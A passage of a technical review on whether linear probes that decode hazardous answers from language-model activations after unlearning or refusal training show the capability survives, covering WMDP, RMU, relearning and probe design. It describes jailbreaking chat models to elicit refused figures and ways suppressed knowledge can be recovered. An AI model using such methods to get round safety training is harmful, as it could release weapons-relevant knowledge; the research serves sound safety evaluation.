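# Whether linear decodability of harmful knowledge after safety training shows the capability survives

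## Harmful knowledge, safety training and linear probes

Large language models learn from large collections of text, some of which covers dangerous subjects such as handling pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Developers then give the models further training, usually called safety training, to stop them from passing this knowledge on. Safety training changes how a model answers questions, but it may not remove what the model learned. Researchers investigate this with linear probes, which are small classifiers that predict something, such as the correct answer to a question, from the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Probes sometimes find the correct answer in a model that no longer gives it, and researchers disagree about how much this proves.

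In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with roughly seven billion weights, on four-option questions about biology relevant to weapons. The model answered 65.5% correctly. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest, it scored 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) examined a copy of Zephyr-7B after a later form of the same unlearning method. Instead of using the model's own answers, Dingeto used a linear classifier on its internal activations to choose among the four options. On questions the model had known beforehand, the classifier chose correctly 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 52%), compared with 91% before unlearning.

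The 29% and the 46% come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them is not an exact measure. The 25% floor is also slightly too low for the classifier, because the same kind of classifier scored between 28% and 40% across eight models on questions whose answers the models had never learned. The 46% is still above that range, but on Qwen2.5-7B, another unlearned model, the classifier fell back to its floor. The Zephyr-7B result might mean that the knowledge is still there and that somebody could recover it. It might also mean that the activations hold a trace too weak to produce an answer, or that the classifier learned part of the biology from its own training examples.

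### Weights, activations and the output matrix

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. The weights form large matrices arranged in layers. Each layer has attention matrices, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and feed-forward matrices, which transform the information at each position separately. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) count seven such matrices per layer in the models they study. LLaMA2-7B, which is about the same size as Zephyr-7B, has 32 layers.

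As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model of this size, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 20 includes the contributions of all the first 20 layers. Unlearning alters the weights, which are shared across all questions, but a probe reads only the activations that the chosen questions produce. For this reason, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, regard linear probes as too weak to detect everything the weights contain.

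After the last layer one more matrix, the output matrix, turns the final activation vector *h* into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W*ₒᵤₜ *h* + *b*ₒᵤₜ

The scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a multiple-choice question, Li and colleagues compare only the logits of the letters A, B, C and D and take the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. The answer therefore comes from comparing four weighted sums over a single activation vector, which makes the output matrix a linear classifier that the developers trained together with the rest of the model.

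### The linear probe

A linear probe is a second classifier of the same form, which an outside observer trains afterwards:

*p* = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

Here *h* is an activation vector from some chosen layer and token, often the last token of the question. *W* has one row for each possible answer, *b* has one number for each, and *p* gives the probability the probe assigns to each answer. To train the probe, the observer keeps the model's weights fixed, runs the model on questions with known answers, records *h* for each question, and adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the average of −log *p*(correct answer).

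A probe's accuracy is informative only on questions it did not train on. Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe on half of their questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this at every layer. They report 1,520 biology questions, which leaves about 760 for training, while *W* has more than 16,000 adjustable numbers. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training half is not evidence that the model's activations encode the answers.

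A toy example shows how a probe and a model can give different answers from the same activations. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and each activation has only two numbers. The output matrix gives A the score *h*₁ and B the score −*h*₁, so the model answers A whenever the first number is positive. Four training questions produce the activations (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), where A is correct, and (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5), where B is correct. The first number is unrelated to the right answer, and the model gets two of the four right. A probe trained on these examples will put all its weight on the second number. Suppose its rows are (0, 2) for A and (0, −2) for B, and *b* is zero. The results for four new questions are as follows.

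| Correct answer | Activation *h* | Model's choice | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0.4) | B | A |
| B | (−0.8, −0.6) | B | B |
| A | (0.9, 0.3) | A | A |
| B | (1.1, 0.1) | A | A |

For the first question, the model's scores are −1 for A and 1 for B, and softmax gives B a probability of 88%. The probe's scores are 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, which gives A a probability of 83%. Of the four questions, the model gets two right, which is chance level, and the probe gets three right.

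In this example, changing the second number by any amount doesn't affect the model's output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. If moving the activation vector in some direction adds the same constant to every logit, softmax cancels the shift, so information along that direction doesn't affect the output. The theorem shows that this can happen in a model, but not that any particular unlearning method causes it. To look for the effect in practice, they trained replacement output matrices on the activations at each layer of unlearned models. Asked a harmless test question about the year of a celebrity's stag party, the model wrongly answered 2004, while the replacement matrix at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005.

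Researchers build their probes in different ways. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, trains a binary classifier to tell them apart, and picks the best layer on a separate development set before using the test questions. Dingeto takes the average difference between the activations at the correct option and at the wrong ones, and scores new options by how far their activations point in that direction. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trains a four-way probe on the model's output logits, a later point in the model than most probes use. Chance accuracy is 50% for a two-option probe and 25% for a four-option probe, so raw accuracies from different papers are not comparable.

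Even comparing a probe's accuracy with chance can mislead. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes image classifiers that had 0% output accuracy on one class of pictures after unlearning it. A linear probe recovered the class 70% to 83% of the time for three unlearning methods and 46% of the time for a fourth. The result for the fourth was about the same as for a network retrained without the class. Chance is 10% because the dataset has ten classes, so a probe can score far above chance on a network that never learned the class. Where researchers can get one, a never-trained baseline (a comparable model trained without the target material) is a safer comparison.

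### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and does not aim to delete what it knows. Much of it is preference training, in which people, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the preferred reply to a dangerous question is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that get past the refusals, then train the model to refuse those as well. Neither procedure specifically trains the model to lose the facts. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which such training, applied after a model's initial training, made only minor changes to its internal knowledge, and one in which a harmful behaviour planted by experimenters survived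 adversarial training.

Unlearning has a more ambitious aim than refusal training. Li and colleagues argue that jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering, can get past refusals but cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. It is therefore not surprising when a probe can read hazardous answers from a refusal-trained model. If a probe can read them from an unlearned model, that is evidence against the method, or at least against the claim that it removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that people use "unlearning" both for removing information and for making it harder to access.

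Every unlearning method needs an account of what to remove, and nearly all also need an account of what to keep, since a model that can answer nothing has also forgotten everything dangerous. The first is the forget set and the second the retain set. Three methods recur in the experiments on probes:

- Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better at the same time. Deeb and Roger write its loss as −Loss(forget) + *α* · Loss(retain), where *α* sets how much the retained material counts.
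- Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from preference training and treats the forget-set text as a reply to be avoided. It lowers the probability of that text relative to the original model, and its push weakens as the probability drops, which makes it less likely than plain gradient difference to wreck the model.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. It changes the weights of a few layers so that forget-set text produces altered activations there, while retain-set text produces nearly the same ones as before.

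Li and colleagues first published RMU under the name CUT. In that version, they compared the model's activations under prompts that called it a novice or an expert in a dangerous field, then pushed the forget-set activations in the novice direction. Gradient difference and NPO penalise the model's output, and any change to its activations is a by-product. RMU directly disturbs the activations a probe reads, so a probe may fail on an RMU model because the activations are scrambled, even if the knowledge remains.

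### WMDP and its harmless stand-ins

Work in this area usually measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark released by Li and colleagues. It has four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (4,157 in one version of the paper and 3,668 in another). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous information, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. The questions are a proxy for hazardous capability, so a high score does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. Unlearning counts as successful when accuracy is near 25% on WMDP with little loss on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses that target, along with the original forget and retain sets.

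Those sets do not contain the questions. The forget set for biology consists of research papers that the question-writers drew on, and the one for cybersecurity consists of text from the code-hosting site GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, which is made up of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets closer to the subject, but unlearning worked better without them, because harmless biology text tended to reteach the model some of the forgotten material. Without them, however, RMU also lowered the model's performance on ordinary virology and computer security.

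*SHRED* (2026) checked how well the forget texts cover the WMDP questions. For 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, at least one long keyword from the correct answer appears in the forget texts, and many of those matches are accidental. So some of the answers were never in the texts that the methods used for unlearning. If a probe finds one of these answers in an unlearned model, the cause may be the choice of forget set, and the result is little evidence about whether the method erases what it targets.

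Much of the research uses harmless subjects, for which experimenters can publish the questions and answers in full. The oldest of these is Harry Potter. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a chat version of LLaMA2-7B on text in which generic words replaced the names and terms of the novels. Lynch and colleagues later tested the resulting model, "Who's Harry Potter", with trivia questions and linear probes. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Experimenters teach these to a model and then try to remove them. A common forget set has 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, any model that hasn't been taught about them can serve as a baseline. MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.

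These stand-ins pose a somewhat different problem from WMDP, not just a smaller one. Ataee and Triantafillou class WMDP as removing a capability, and TOFU and the news part of MUSE as closer to undoing the influence of particular documents. A model learns a set of invented biographies late, in one short round of training, and a small change to the weights may be enough to remove them. Its knowledge of viruses comes from many texts throughout its original training, and much of that knowledge is tied to biology that the model should keep.

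## The argument from a readable answer to a surviving capability

When a probe picks out answers that a model no longer gives, it is natural to say that the knowledge is still there. That can mean any of four things:

- The answers are decodable: a probe can predict them from the model's activations on questions it did not train on.
- The answers are stored: the model's weights depend on them, whether or not they show up in activations or outputs.
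- The answers are in use: changing them inside the model changes what it outputs now.
- The answers are recoverable: a small, specified change that does not itself carry the answers makes the model produce them.

Dingeto's 46% result on the unlearned Zephyr-7B suggests that some answers were decodable. People who worry about misuse mostly want to know whether such answers are recoverable, and inferring that from decodability takes several steps.

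### How the four claims come apart

A model can store a fact that a probe cannot read. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each containing six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly and predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But before the token immediately preceding the company's name, a nearly linear probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy, against a baseline of 1.5%. At that token, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models had learned the employer as a continuation of the preceding facts in the biography, and had not tied it to the person's name.

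These stored facts were also hard to recover. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the single-biography models on questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half, and the models got only 9.7% right. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%, and the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text. The single-biography models could still recite the biographies word for word when given the right opening, so their facts were recoverable with that kind of prompt but mostly not by training on questions. A claim that knowledge is or isn't recoverable is incomplete unless it specifies the method tried.

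Stored facts are not always this hard to extract. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), measured memorized and extractable knowledge separately. Its scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of knowledge it contains, held for memorized knowledge and largely for extractable knowledge too. Most facts about viruses appear in the training data in many texts and wordings, so they probably resemble the five-biography case more than the single-biography one.

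A probe can also pick the right answer when the model never stored it, because the question may contain the answer or the wrong options may be easy to spot. Such clues may explain why Dingeto's classifier beat chance on questions whose answers the models had never learned.

Probe accuracy may not show whether a model uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not affect the model's prediction. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count at the objects' positions, yet replacing the activations there flipped predictions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared probing with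 swapping activations in BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place they tried, but swapping in activations from another pair of sentences changed the answer in the way logic predicts at only a few of those places.

A model can use a fact that its weights don't store, such as one it has just read in the prompt, and a refusal-trained model may store an answer but not use it when someone asks for it directly. If a jailbreak then elicits the answer, the answer was recoverable even though the model wasn't using it. In principle, a model could also use a fact that isn't recoverable, if the fact influences its choice between two options but no small change gets the model to state it.

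An answer can be recoverable even if a probe can't decode it or the model no longer stores it. A little training may bring back an answer that a probe missed because it was applied to the wrong layer or token, and a model that has lost a fact may be able to infer it from facts it has kept. Conversely, a probe may detect a signal of an answer that is too weak for the model to write it out, even after some retraining.

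### The premises

The argument from a probe result to a surviving capability runs as follows:

1. A probe scores well on held-out questions.
2. The score reflects what the model stored, and not what the probe learned from its own training examples or what the question gave away.
3. The model can use that information, or could after a small change.
4. Answering such questions amounts to having the capability.

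Therefore the capability survives.

An experimenter can check the first premise, the probe's score, directly. Comparing that score with one from an untrained model helps establish the second premise, that the score reflects stored knowledge. Testing the third premise requires an experiment that changes the model, and testing the fourth requires measuring what somebody could do with the answers.

A working probe establishes the third premise only in a limited sense. The model and probe together can answer held-out questions, which is a form of recovery through a small change. But a multiple-choice probe only makes a single choice among options that somebody else wrote. Writing out an answer requires the model to produce many tokens in a row, and reasoning with the answer requires the model's later layers to be able to use it. A good probe score doesn't show whether the model can do either.

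Li and colleagues tested part of the fourth premise. As a private test, they used 122 biology questions that they had removed from WMDP as too sensitive. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to performance on more hazardous ones. However, the comparison only tests question-answering, not whether a model can give practical help.

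In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) make a version of this argument about refusal training. They jailbroke three chat models to get figures that such models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They then gave each model a neutral sentence that only named the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations. On the largest model, the correlation between the predicted and jailbroken answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Probes that they trained on the models from before any refusal training sometimes also worked on the chat versions.

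Many of these questions have no reliable true answer. The probes were trained on the model's jailbroken answers and predicted what the model would say, so the jailbreaks had already shown that the answers were recoverable. The probes add evidence about where the answers came from. If a probe can already read a model's figure for a country when the model processes a neutral sentence about that country, the model probably did not make the figure up in response to the jailbreak. In unlearning experiments, there are often no jailbroken answers, so experimenters take the labels from a benchmark instead. The argument that the capability survives then depends much more on the probe result.

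### The argument from a failed probe

Developers may want to argue in the opposite direction, from a failed probe to a removed capability:

1. A probe does no better on the unlearned model than on a never-trained baseline.
2. If the model still stored the information, the probe would have found it.
3. Information that the probe cannot find will not come back after a small change.
4. Losing these answers amounts to losing the capability.

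Therefore the capability is gone.

One working probe is enough to show that some information is readable, but one failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because a probe at another layer or token, or another kind of decoder, might reveal it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail because the information has a form that a linear classifier cannot recover well. The survey treats decodability as a matter of degree, since a decoder may need more data or more complexity to reach the same information. The choice of token also matters. In the single-biography models, a probe placed too early in the text would have wrongly suggested that the models had stored nothing about anyone's employer. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that generate text and recovered answers that linear probes had missed in RMU models.

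A probe sometimes fails because the model lacks the information. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes did much worse on questions about political figures and synthetic names than on questions about countries. The jailbroken models still gave numbers for these people. But a model has no information about an invented person, so it may have made the numbers up, leaving little for a probe to find. Distinguishing this case from one where the probe was applied in the wrong place requires other evidence about what information the model has.

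### Why "decodable is not used" needs restating

The usual objection to arguments from probes is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can find information that is useless for a model's task. They trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained small nonlinear probes to tell past from present tense. For one type of classifier, the probes were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the classifier was trained on mixed tenses and 50% by chance.

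Much of the tense information in the classifiers came from the word vectors they started with, which already carried it from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on ordinary mixed-tense data but started from random word vectors, probe accuracy dropped from 82% to 61%. A model can therefore carry information for reasons unrelated to its current task.

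People who object that a model may not use the decoded information usually want to explain its current behaviour, and unused information can mislead them. But this objection doesn't settle whether a capability survives safety training. The training is meant to stop the model from using hazardous knowledge to answer certain questions, so if it worked at all, developers expect that knowledge to be unused, whether the training erased it or only cut it off from the output. A more relevant objection is that decodable knowledge may not be recoverable.

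Some existing evidence addresses the older version. Shrivastava and Holtzman claim that refused information is in active use, not merely "leftover". They asked the models to compare thousands of pairs, for example which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores items so that higher-scoring ones tend to win their comparisons. For two of the questions about occupations, the ranking correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. This result is weaker than their claim, because the probe and the comparisons could both reflect the same stored associations even if the model never uses the direction that the probe found. They did not alter the activations to check, and they needed a jailbreak for the comparisons too, so the result doesn't show that the information affects the models' ordinary answers.

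A more direct test is to remove the information that a probe found and see whether the model does worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier removal tests in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably track how much the information mattered to the task. These tests are hard to use after successful safety training because the model already does badly on the relevant questions, so its score can't drop much further.

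### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger and colleagues give a small example of information that is decodable but not in use. Their network takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k* and *k*. The output is a weighted sum of these units:

output = 0 · (*i* + *j*) + 1 · (*i* + *j* + *k*) + 0 · *k*

For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly by copying the unit that holds it. But that unit has an output weight of zero, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

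The following extension of the example, which is not from their paper, illustrates what can happen after safety training. Suppose the training cuts the output weight of the *i* + *j* + *k* unit from 1 to 0. The network now outputs 0 for every input, although its hidden units still hold 5, 9 and 4. The table shows three ways to get the sums back.

| Output weights for *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k* | Output for (2, 3, 4) | Output for (1, 1, 1) |
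|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (after the cut) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 (restoring the old weight) | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 (connecting the two unused units) | 9 | 3 |
| ⅓, ⅔, ⅓ (retraining all three weights from zero) | 9 | 3 |

Connecting the *i* + *j* unit and the *k* unit, neither of which the original network used, works because 5 + 4 is also 9, and the two units add up to the right total for any other input too. The last row shows the weights that gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, reaches if it starts with all three at zero and minimizes the squared error on enough varied sums. For (2, 3, 4), that network outputs 9, with 6 coming through the old route and 3 through the new one. All three repaired networks give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell from the answers which route each network uses.

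Relearning can build a new mechanism from information that the model never used before. If the model's answers come back, the information behind them was probably still there, but the mechanism that first produced them may be gone. Conversely, if a developer blocks only the original mechanism, other parts of the network may be able to produce the same answers.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies how erased knowledge returns in networks that learn logical clauses. When the experimenters erased a clause and then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated clauses, the erased one could re-emerge. They propose two explanations. The erasure may have moved the weights so little that a small, almost random shift undoes it. Or the clauses may share features, so that training on one pushes the weights back towards what another needs. In both explanations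 the network returns to its old solution, but the adding network shows that a model could also find a different one.

Retraining can also put an answer into a network that had lost it. Suppose the safety training had instead silenced both units that contain *k*, leaving only *i* + *j*. Retraining could then set that unit's output weight to 1.8, which gives the correct answer for the input (2, 3, 4), since 1.8 × 5 = 9. The network still can't add three numbers in general, because the same weight gives 3.6 for (1, 1, 1) instead of 3.

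This is why the definition of "recoverable" excludes changes that themselves supply the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states this condition formally, requiring that the retraining data share no items with the data whose recovery the experimenter measures. That requirement is necessary but not quite sufficient, because a paraphrase of a target passage counts as a separate item and a model could still learn the fact from it.

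The adding network's inputs contain everything needed to compute the answer, while a question to a language model about a virus normally does not contain the fact needed to answer it. The example shows how a network can connect and disconnect information, but it does not help determine whether a particular fact is still in a model's weights.

### What an output matrix can ignore

The theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues about shifts that softmax cancels also covers directions to which the output matrix responds only weakly. Let *S* be the sensitive answer, *R* the final activation vector and *v* a direction of length one. They split *R* into four parts:

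*R* = *r*₀ + (*μ*ₛ + *ζ*)*v* + *ξ*

Here *r*₀ is the average activation vector, *μ*ₛ is how far the answer *S* pushes the activations along *v* on average, *ζ* is random variation along *v*, and *ξ* is everything in the other directions. To measure how strongly the output matrix *W* responds to *v*, they define

Δ(*v*) = min over *λ* of max |*Wv* − *λ***1**|

where **1** is a vector of ones and the maximum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Subtracting *λ* takes out the part that softmax cancels. If Δ(*v*) is zero, the output does not respond to *v* at all. If it is at most a small number *ε*, the output barely responds.

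The theorem gives one bound for the activations and one for the output:

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(*μ*ₛ)/*τ*²)

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ *ε*² Var(*μ*ₛ)

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Z* is the output token, *C* is the question together with the answer so far, and *τ*² is the variance of *ζ*. *N*(*μ*ₛ) is the entropy power of *μ*ₛ, a measure of spread that equals the variance when *μ*ₛ follows a bell curve. The activations therefore contain a minimum amount of information about the answer that doesn't depend on the output matrix, while the information in the output has a small upper limit that shrinks to zero with *ε*.

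As a made-up example, suppose *μ*ₛ follows a bell curve with variance 3, *τ*² is 1 and *ε* is 0.01. Then the activations contain at least one bit of information about *S*, enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, while the output contains at most about 0.0004 bits.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove the lower bound using only the position of *R* along *v*, which is a signal plus noise, and a standard inequality for the spread of such a sum. For the upper bound, they compare two possible answers. Replacing one with the other changes each logit by at most *ε* times the distance between the two answers' values of *μ*ₛ, apart from the shift that softmax cancels. This has little effect on the output probabilities when *ε* is small.

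The result depends on strong assumptions. Both *ζ* and *ξ* must be independent of the question and the answer, so every trace of the answer has to lie along *v*. In a real model, the trace may extend into directions that affect the output. The theorem also requires random noise in the activations, but in a model with fixed weights, the question and the preceding tokens normally determine the activations completely. The two formulas therefore do not give reliable numbers for an actual model. They are not needed for the central point that an answer can be decodable from the activations even when the output does not reveal it.

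The theorem does not prove that the information is recoverable. In the adding network, changing one weight restored the answers. In a language model, somebody would have to find the right direction and connect it to the right tokens for many different answers. The theorem gives no upper bound on how large that change must be or how many of the answers they would need to know already. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe their result as showing that activations can "retain the underlying knowledge". If that means knowledge that somebody could get back out of the model, showing it requires a recovery experiment.

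## What probes find in models after unlearning and safety training

Most published probing experiments use unlearned models, and very few use refusal-trained ones. When an unlearning method acted on the model's outputs, probes have usually still found the target information in the activations. For RMU, which acts on the activations, one kind of probe found almost none of this information and another found a good deal of it.

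### Harry Potter trivia

Lynch and colleagues ran an early test on "Who's Harry Potter", the chat model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the novels. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The questions came in an easy and a hard version, and the wrong answers in the hard version were more plausible and closer to the novels. The researchers trained one probe per layer on the last-token activations of both the unlearned model and the original LLaMA2-7B chat model.

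On easy questions, supervised linear probes, which learn from labelled answers, were about equally accurate on the original and unlearned models. On hard questions, the probes were less accurate on the unlearned model, by a gap that Lynch and colleagues call "noticeable but relatively small". On both versions, the probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

They also tried an unsupervised method called Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in the activations along which the two possible answers to a question are classified in opposite ways. It needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "correct". On easy questions it worked about equally well on both models, although its accuracy fell sharply at some layers of the unlearned one. On hard questions it barely did as well as the models' own answers and varied from layer to layer, so it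 is hard to conclude anything about either model from those results.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because a probe is most informative when a model has stopped giving the answers, and the unlearned model mostly still gave them. To test their method, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 grade how much knowledge of the novels appeared when the model continued Harry Potter passages, and the unlearned model scored 77% below the original. The gap was much smaller on the two-option trivia questions, and the unlearned model did better than the original on questions that asked for a short written answer. The training probably taught the model to avoid Harry Potter names and terms more than it removed the facts.

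### Image classifiers with a misaligned last layer

Image classifiers can stop predicting a class entirely, which makes the comparison cleaner. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used several unlearning methods to remove whole classes from trained networks. They then trained linear probes on the activations that feed the last layer. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes for two of their experiments. The first removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and the second removed 20 of the 200 in Tiny-ImageNet.

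| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | Tiny-ImageNet, output | Tiny-ImageNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Random-label | 0.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

Random-label trains the network on wrong labels for the pictures it is meant to forget. SCRUB pushes the network's answers on those pictures away from the original network's answers, and NegGrad+ trains the network to do worse on them while preserving its performance on the rest.

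Gao and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods leave the forgotten classes readable at close to the original accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that holds for Random-label, but SCRUB and NegGrad+ have lower probe scores than a network retrained without the class. The Tiny-ImageNet results support the conclusion much better. There the retrained network's score drops to 30%, while all three unlearned networks stay above 54%. Results for single classes can be erratic. When they removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85% on the retrained network and only 75% on the original.

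Their explanation for the readable classes starts from a pattern called neural collapse, which appears late in the training of many classifiers. The activations for each class bunch tightly around their average, the class averages move as far apart as possible, and the output weights for each class point towards that class's average. Gao and colleagues measure how well the last layer still fits a class *k* by

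misalignment = ‖ *w*ₖ/‖*w*ₖ‖ − (*μ*ₖ − *μ*)/‖*μ*ₖ − *μ*‖ ‖

where *w*ₖ is the row of output weights for the class, *μ*ₖ is the average activation vector for the class and *μ* is the average over all classes. The value is 0 if the two directions agree and 2 if they are opposite. After unlearning, they found that the weights and averages stayed closely aligned for the retained classes but not for the forgotten ones.

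Misalignment is enough to make a class disappear from the output. Suppose a network has ten classes, *μ* is zero, and each class's output weights equal its average, which has length one. When the averages lie as far apart as possible, the inner product of any two is −1/9. A typical picture of a cat then scores 1 for "cat" and −1/9 for every other class. If the signs of the "cat" weights are reversed, the same picture scores −1 for "cat" and −1/9 for the others, so the network never answers "cat". A picture of a dog still scores 1 for "dog", with 1/9 for "cat" and −1/9 for the rest, so the network still classifies it correctly. The activations haven't changed, and a new linear classifier could separate the cats as easily as before.

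Gao and colleagues prove that, if the original network shows neural collapse, changing the last layer alone can remove a class from the output while preserving accuracy on the others. When they restricted existing unlearning methods to the last layer, output accuracies were comparable to those of the full methods. Output accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has lost a class or its last layer no longer connects to it. They then required each class's output weights to equal its average activation vector during unlearning, so that a method couldn't succeed by misaligning the two, and probes recovered much less.

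Training can't hide a single fact in a language model in quite this way. A classifier has a separate row of output weights for each class, but a language model has one for each token, and the token for a year or a common word is part of the answer to many questions. Reversing that row would damage all of those answers. To suppress one fact, training has to change how the model processes particular questions, which may or may not leave the answer readable by a probe.

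### Code models and retired library functions

Code models may keep suggesting functions that software libraries have deprecated. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) tests four unlearning methods on code models with about seven billion weights, stored at reduced precision. One method combines gradient ascent with a term that protects other knowledge. At every stage of unlearning checked, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage as well as they did in the original models. The models also resumed suggesting deprecated functions after a little further training.

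The experimenters conclude that the methods suppress the old patterns without erasing them. The probe result alone only partly supports this, because telling old code from new is easier than writing the old code. If a probe reads activations from code that contains the function call, it may be able to classify the code from the function's name alone. A model that has learned to avoid deprecated functions may also need to recognise them, so some of the information the probes found could help it behave as intended.

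### Linear probes on RMU models

RMU produced the main contrary result. The version of the WMDP paper that gives the method this name replaces the earlier novice direction with a random one. For text in the forget set, it trains the model to minimize

forget loss = average over tokens *t* of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

where *h*(*t*) is the activation vector at one chosen layer, **u** is a fixed random direction and *c* sets its length. In this version, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and accuracy for the larger model Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

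Li and colleagues then trained their four-way linear probes at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing in both biology and cybersecurity, and for models of different sizes. They take this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously say that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

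That caution seems right. RMU leaves the weights before those three layers unchanged, so the early activations are the same as the original model's, and a probe there can't show what the unlearning did. The weights after the three layers are also unchanged, so they still store any facts about viruses that they stored before, although they now receive disturbed activations as input.

In the extreme case, the forget loss would reach zero on every hazardous question, and every token of those questions would have the same activation vector, *c***u**, at the chosen layer. The later layers could not distinguish one question from another, so no probe on them could do better than guessing, even though most of the model's weights had not changed. RMU should therefore produce chance-level probe accuracy whether or not the knowledge remains in the weights.

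### Probes that write out an answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models with a probe that writes its answers. For each layer, they took a copy of the model's output matrix and trained it to produce the correct answers from that layer's activations, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The training minimized

average of −Σₜ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *h*(*q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁))

where *q* is the question, *a*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the correct answer and *h* is the activation vector after the model has processed the question and the earlier answer tokens. They trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. When the probe answers a new question, each token it chooses goes back into the model, so the model's own layers process the partial answer before the probe picks the next token.

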